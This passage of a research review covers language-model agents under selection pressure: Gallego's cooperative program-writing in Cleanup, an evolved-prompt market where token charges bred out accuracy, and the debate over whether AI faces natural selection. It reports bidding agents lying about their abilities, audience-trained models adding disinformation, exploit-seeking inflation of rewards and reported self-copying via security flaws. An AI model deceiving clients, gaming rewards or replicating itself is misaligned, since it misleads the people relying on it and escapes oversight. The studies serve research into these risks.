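Gallego allowed three revisions and repeated the whole procedure three times for each condition. In this version of Cleanup, an agent loses 1 point each time it fires a cleaning shot, so an agent that cleans can finish with a negative score.

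In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. In both, the model's task was to achieve the highest reward per agent, so the social measures were extra information and not goals.

This loop contains no selection, because each new program replaces the previous one even if it does worse. Any improvement therefore comes from how the model rewrites the code. Some of the rise in generosity in the Donor Game came about in the same way.

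The table shows average efficiency. An efficiency of 2.75 corresponds to 275 points per agent.

| Game and model | First program | Revised, average reward only | Revised, with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

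Revision helped in every case, but the social measures mattered much more in Cleanup than in Gathering. With Gemini, they also raised equality in Cleanup from 0.13 to 0.54 and sustainability from 386 to 433. A simple reinforcement learner using a lookup table scored −0.16 in Cleanup, but Gallego did not test the deep networks that others have trained on this game.

Gallego reproduces programs written with and without the social measures. One that Gemini or Claude wrote from the average reward alone let only four of the ten agents clean the river, each starting at a different level of pollution. One written with the social measures sent up to seven agents to the river as pollution rose, and moved them to where a shot would remove the most waste. In Gathering, a program written from the average reward divided the map into strips but also had agents shoot and chase each other, which is pointless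 when the victim's loss counts as much as the attacker's gain. The program written with the social measures assigned each apple to the nearest agent and did not have agents shoot.

Gallego also tested GEPA, a prompt-evolution method that revises the instructions to the model instead of the program. With Gemini and only the average reward as feedback, GEPA reached an efficiency of 0.77 in Cleanup, compared with 1.79 when Gemini revised its program using the same feedback.

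GEPA's equality score was −1.75. In a group of ten where nobody finishes below zero, the lowest possible score is 0.1, which occurs when one agent has all the points. So some agents must have finished below zero, most likely because they lost points by cleaning while others took the apples.

### One average, two opposite mistakes

A Cleanup program can clean too little, so that few apples grow. It can also clean too much, so that the cost of cleaning uses up the gains and few agents are left to pick. The two mistakes can produce the same average reward, as in this invented example:

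| | Too little cleaning | Too much cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 2 | 8 |
| Shots fired by each cleaner | 50 | 100 |
| Apples eaten by each of the others | 75 | 650 |
| Total for the group | 600 − 100 = 500 | 1,300 − 800 = 500 |
| Average reward | 50 | 50 |
| Equality | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The first group needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer. A model given only the average of 50 has no basis for choosing between these changes. The code it wrote specifies how many agents should clean, but doesn't show whether that number was enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a later version of Gallego's paper, calls this problem feedback aliasing.

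In the example, equality differs between the two cases. Sustainability can also help distinguish them, because it falls if apples stop growing early in the game. Efficiency adds no information, since it is the average reward on another scale. Gathering has no job that lowers an agent's own reward and that agents can do too much or too little of, which fits the small effect of the social measures there.

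The explanation is convincing, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gemini's results in Cleanup ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. When Gallego reused the setup with social measures as the starting point for a later study, efficiency averaged only 1.93 with Gemini and 0.86 with Claude. Those figures are closer to the earlier results for the average reward alone than to those with the social measures.

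### Total return or the worst-off agent

The later study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added an outer loop that redesigns the search. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 could change the instructions, feedback, ready-made functions and number of revisions. After each change, Gemini or Claude Sonnet wrote and revised programs under the new setup. The agent kept the change only if the resulting program beat the best score so far in games from fresh starting points. Across 12 runs, it kept 47 changes and discarded 46, so the outer loop does involve selection.

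In Cleanup, four runs used the group's total return as the score and four used the return of the worst-off agent. The results are averages over two runs for each model and score.

| Model and score | Efficiency | Equality | Return of worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, before redesign | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, total return | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
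| Claude, before redesign | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude, total return | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Selecting programs by the group's total score raised that total substantially but lowered the worst-off agent's score. When programs were selected by the worst-off agent's score instead, Gemini's groups reached almost the same total, and their lowest-scoring agent came close to the average of 316 points. Claude's groups lost about 18% of their efficiency under this second criterion, a loss Gallego attributes to the model's difficulty writing more complicated schedules.

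The two scores led agents to divide the work differently. In the best Gemini run for total return, the lowest-numbered agents always cleaned, and more joined them as pollution rose. Total return does not depend on who does the cleaning, so it did not reward taking turns.

In the best Gemini run for the worst-off agent, agents took turns cleaning and picking apples. The program added each agent's number to the number of 50-step periods so far and kept the last digit. Agents whose digit was 1, 4 or 8 cleaned, and the other seven picked apples. Every agent therefore cleaned for 300 of the 1,000 steps.

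All four runs that selected programs by the worst-off agent's score produced an explicit way of sharing the cleaning, and none of the four that selected by the total score did. Three used rotation. In the fourth, all agents started cleaning when waste covered more than 22% of the river and stopped when it fell below 8%. The idea of rotation came mostly from the coding agent. Its own instructions did not mention rotation, but it wrote the idea into the instructions for the model that produced the programs, in one case with nearly the exact formula.

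With a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, selecting on the worst-off agent's score produced a higher total than selecting on the total itself (efficiency of 1.71 versus 0.87). Gallego suggests that sharing the work fairly forced the program to coordinate its agents, which also raised output. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run.

In Gathering, selection on total return was enough to bring equality above 0.94 in all four runs, because no agent has to do work that earns no reward. Equality is a poor goal by itself. In one Cleanup run with GEPA and Claude, every agent cleaned and nobody ate. Equality was 1.00, but the agents lost an average of 287 points each.

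When Gallego asked a model to look for exploits, it found ways to inflate both the reward and the social measures. An inspection of the final setups from the follow-up's 12 ordinary runs found no such exploits. The follow-up did not let the coding agent change the game, the scoring or the safety checks.

### Shared rules instead of shared code

A group can also share written rules that each agent interprets for itself. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved such rules for six language-model agents that gathered materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the agent that had contributed least was eliminated. Each set of rules received a group score, which rose with output and survival and fell with attacks and theft.

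The best evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for human-written principles of being helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt. The highest possible score was 0.6 because four of the six agents always had to be removed. Specific instructions, such as depositing materials immediately, worked better than general principles. Agents with the evolved rules used 0.9% of their actions to communicate, compared with 62.2% under the human-written principles.

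In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) then tested their shared rules against outsiders, which Gallego did not do. They put three agents with the cooperative rules in a similar world with three rivals, whose rules evolved for 30 generations. At first, the rivals' score counted only their own group's success, and they evolved to build things rather than attack. The researchers then selected the rivals by how far they were ahead of the cooperators.

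Even so, the cooperative rules stayed ahead in every generation, by 0.27 points on average. When both sides' rules evolved, neither had a lasting advantage. When the rivals could observe everyone and the cooperators only their own side, the rivals led in 25 of 30 generations and finished 0.415 points ahead. Each result comes from one run, with only two games to score each set of rules.

Kumar and colleagues also report that rules evolved for free-riders in a public goods game scored as well as those evolved for cooperators, at about 0.78. This is weak evidence that free-riding was unprofitable, because the score rewarded use of the shared pool and penalized free-riding within a side but left out the money that agents kept for themselves.

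### If one agent runs a different program

Gallego acknowledges that the social dilemma becomes a coordination problem when every agent runs the same program. The programs never faced an agent that maximises its own return within the rules, and Gallego leaves groups whose members run different programs to future work.

Judging by the code, if one of the permanent cleaners in the total-return program switched to picking apples, pollution would rise until the program sent another agent to the river, and the agent that switched would get clean water without cleaning. In the rotating program, an agent that skipped its turns would gain 300 steps for picking apples, while all ten agents would share the harm from a dirtier river. Neither program makes an agent's role depend on whether the others have done their share of the cleaning. If programs spread according to each agent's own return, one that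 only picks apples would probably displace both.

Willis and colleagues had language models write programs under selfish or public-spirited instructions, and the results support this concern. In the public goods game, groups using programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini earned far less once the public-spirited share fell to around 40%. When users copied successful peers, 40% still used public-spirited instructions in groups of four, but only 11% did in groups of 64. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, which provides some assortment.

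Programs might protect themselves by reading each other's code before they play. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own program. Cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each program cooperates only after confirming that the other will too.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read the other player's code. They instructed it to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, or to use deception where it helped. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest programs and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for any coin but costs the other player 2 by taking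 a coin of that player's colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. Access to the code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. The programs also used that access much less after the first round.

Copies of one model also cooperate much less well than copies of one program. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Five copies of a model played together, each choosing its own actions and unable to communicate. Over repeated games, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in Harvest. In a group of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean to its own disadvantage, but it could not stop the apples in Harvest from running out.

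One could test Gallego's programs directly by freezing nine copies and having a language model write a tenth program to maximise its own return. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) already provides a method, in which a language model reads its opponents' programs and writes the best reply it can find. If the tenth program earned more than the shared program without breaking the game's rules, the cooperation would depend on someone making every agent run the same code.

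## Prompts selected by a simulated market

The agents in this experiment do not play a social dilemma with one another, because they never meet, trade or communicate, and none can help or harm another. The experiment is relevant because each agent's survival depends on its own profit, as in many of the populations described earlier, and because selection for profit damaged a trait that earned nothing.

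### Two markets and a control

Pilgrim and colleagues built populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other instead charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and chose a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent, which also started with 1,000 units.

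To break even, an agent in the first market had to get 80% of its answers right, and an agent in the second had to write no more than 100 tokens per answer. The average agent began at 37% correct and about 310 tokens per answer.

Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The instruction for rewriting prompts did not mention accuracy or cost, so unlike in the Donor Game, knowledge of past success could not guide the new prompts.

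Mutation bias was still possible, as in the Donor Game. To measure it, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each market and the control ten times.

### Accuracy rose in one market and collapsed in the other

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
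|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Neither change in the control was statistically significant, but a test with ten runs could easily miss a real tendency towards longer and more careful answers. If that tendency existed, selection in the token market had to overcome it.

The same tendency may have helped in the market that fined errors. Final accuracy there was significantly higher than in the control, but token use was not significantly higher. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection and leave the fourth, the rise in token use, unexplained. The control may overstate the effect of rewriting in this market, because it replaced two agents per round while the market replaced an average of 0.74.

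When the runs ended, the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units per round. Selection would probably have shortened the answers further if the runs had continued.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other. They are linked because a language model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Across 1,751 agents, their correlation was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the control (0.78), so it comes from the model, not the markets.

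Price's equation leads to the same conclusion, because it uses the covariance between a trait and fitness regardless of what causes it. In the token market, each extra token lowered an agent's profit by 1. Agents that wrote more were also more accurate, so accurate agents tended to earn less, and selection reduced accuracy.

The evolved prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations when errors brought fines. When tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others banned any reasoning or explanation.

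The token market also eliminated most family lines. In 8 of its 10 runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. The largest line made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% where errors brought fines and 32% in the control. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer goes bankrupt in the fifth round, so a founder with much shorter answers could soon become the ancestor of most replacements. If the payment rule then changed, careful working could return only through new rewrites, because the lines that had practised it would be gone.

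Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for both errors and tokens. The averages from their two markets roughly indicate how large the fine for an error would need to be. The careful population wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse one, and its error rate was 84 percentage points lower. Careful working would therefore be cheaper only if the fine was more than about 340 times the charge per token. With a smaller fine, accuracy might still fall.

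### How this differs from reward gaming

Profits improved while the answers became useless, which resembles reward gaming, but no agent exploited the payment rule, because none had access to it. Each terse agent followed its prompt, and the program copied the prompts that happened to cost less. By contrast, the model that Gallego asked to look for exploits was told which measures to inflate.

The distinction affects how an overseer could detect the problem. Searching the agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating would turn up none. The overseer could detect the decline only by checking the answers or comparing prompts from different generations.

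The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. Accuracy probably depends more on written working in long multiplication than in most jobs. A customer who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the risk to be greater where checking is impossible or nobody does it.

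### Bidders that misstate their abilities

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies lying in a simulated bidding contest. Two language-model agents compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client chooses between them based only on what they say. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants a website quickly and cheaply, but one developer can meet only the budget and the other only the deadline. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared the bidders' statements with their profiles.

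Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, reflected on the reasons and rewrote its instructions once. This is learning by a single agent, without a population in which success determines which agents are copied.

When the prompts neither allowed nor forbade deception, the results changed as follows. Each range covers all six models.

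| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |

The agents already lied in most sessions, so rewriting increased deception but did not create it. The jump in contracts won is hard to interpret because, before rewriting, the two bidders' reported win rates add up to at most 12%, although the client was supposed to name one of them as the winner.

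Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that a rare honest bidder could not spread among deceptive ones. Their experiment does not test this, because a test would require a population in which the more successful type became more common.

In a test with three models and ten scenarios, they also advised some agents to win honestly and others to deceive. Strategies developed under advice to deceive worked better in new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with them, while Qwen won 67% with a strategy developed under advice to be honest. However, the basic instructions still permitted deception, and the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi even when they were advised to be honest. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well truthful bidders would do.

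Lying also brought no later penalty in this contest, because the client never found out whether the winner could do the job. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the effects of reputation over time.

### Models trained for audience approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, 20 audience members played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

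This method selects texts and discards the less popular one, but it does not select agents. One model learns, and no model replaces another.

The table gives results for the second version. The first column of figures shows how often the trained model's messages beat the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales pitches) or disinformation (for the rest).

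| Task and model | Won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to remain truthful. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which both increased for both models.

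Even after the largest relative increase, 189% for Qwen's social media posts, more than 95% of the posts were unflagged. Deception and approval did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Invented details may be a by-product of the vivid, specific style that audiences like, which would make them another correlated trait, but El and Zou did not test this.

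The only test with real people also found a gain in approval. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

In all these experiments, the damage occurred when payment or approval did not depend on the truth. The token market paid for wrong answers, the client could not see the bidders' profiles, and the simulated audience judged messages by their appeal. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for errors, the same kind of selection made the agents more accurate.

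### Will AI systems undergo natural selection?

People disagree about whether selection will shape AI systems outside the laboratory. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy the designs that succeed.

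Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at the expense of people, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. Competitors would then have to copy the rival or lose business. He also argues that kinship and reciprocity, which support cooperation among animals, would give advanced AI systems little reason to treat humans well.

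In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich replied that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied. Selfishness usually results from blind selection, in which nobody chooses, so Hendrycks would have to show that AI faces that kind of selection.

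Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies does not settle the matter. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are obscure. They also point out that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people breed fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources could be very dangerous.

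In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They consider ecosystem scenarios a much nearer threat than Boudry does. When he criticised the paper, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws, though they concede that this is not yet a result of evolution. They also warn that breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only a system's behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

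In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders did not understand genetics either but still got the traits they selected for. He also argues that language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone, whereas a moth leaves more descendants if its disguise works.

### What the prompt market adds to the dispute

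Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classifies the evolution of system prompts as domesticated because people define the benchmarks and control the copying. By this criterion, the prompt market is a case of breeding, since Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the payment rules and the program that copied the prompts, and their agents could not reproduce on their own. The experiment is therefore not evidence that AI systems are about to escape human control.

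It does show that controlling reproduction is not enough to get the traits one wants. A company that kept only its cheapest prompts could breed out accuracy without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich allow for this when they mention crop breeders who accidentally produced poisonous potatoes. Their main claim is that breeding need not create a drive for dominance, and arithmetic errors don't contradict that claim.

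The result only partly supports the warning from Müller and colleagues. They worry about rare failures that tests would miss, but most answers in the token market were wrong, and anyone who checked a few would have noticed.

The experiment is a stronger challenge to Boudry's claim about deception. In a market like this one, a prompt's spread depends on how much the agent using it earns. If Ying and colleagues' bidders competed under the same rules, and lying won contracts, prompts that led to convincing lies would leave more copies. This would create the link between deception and reproduction that Boudry says language models lack, even though people would still control the copying. None of these studies has tested this possibility.

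The two sides are closer on policy. The three researchers want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. But neither measure would have prevented the fall in accuracy, because the agents never copied themselves and people controlled the process throughout.

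In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether a system can create new copies, pass on prompts or other parts, vary them, select among them and act on the outside world. The prompt market has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents can only submit answers. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which system prompts descend from which. Such records would have shown one family of terse prompts replacing the others in the token market, but someone would still have had to check the arithmetic.
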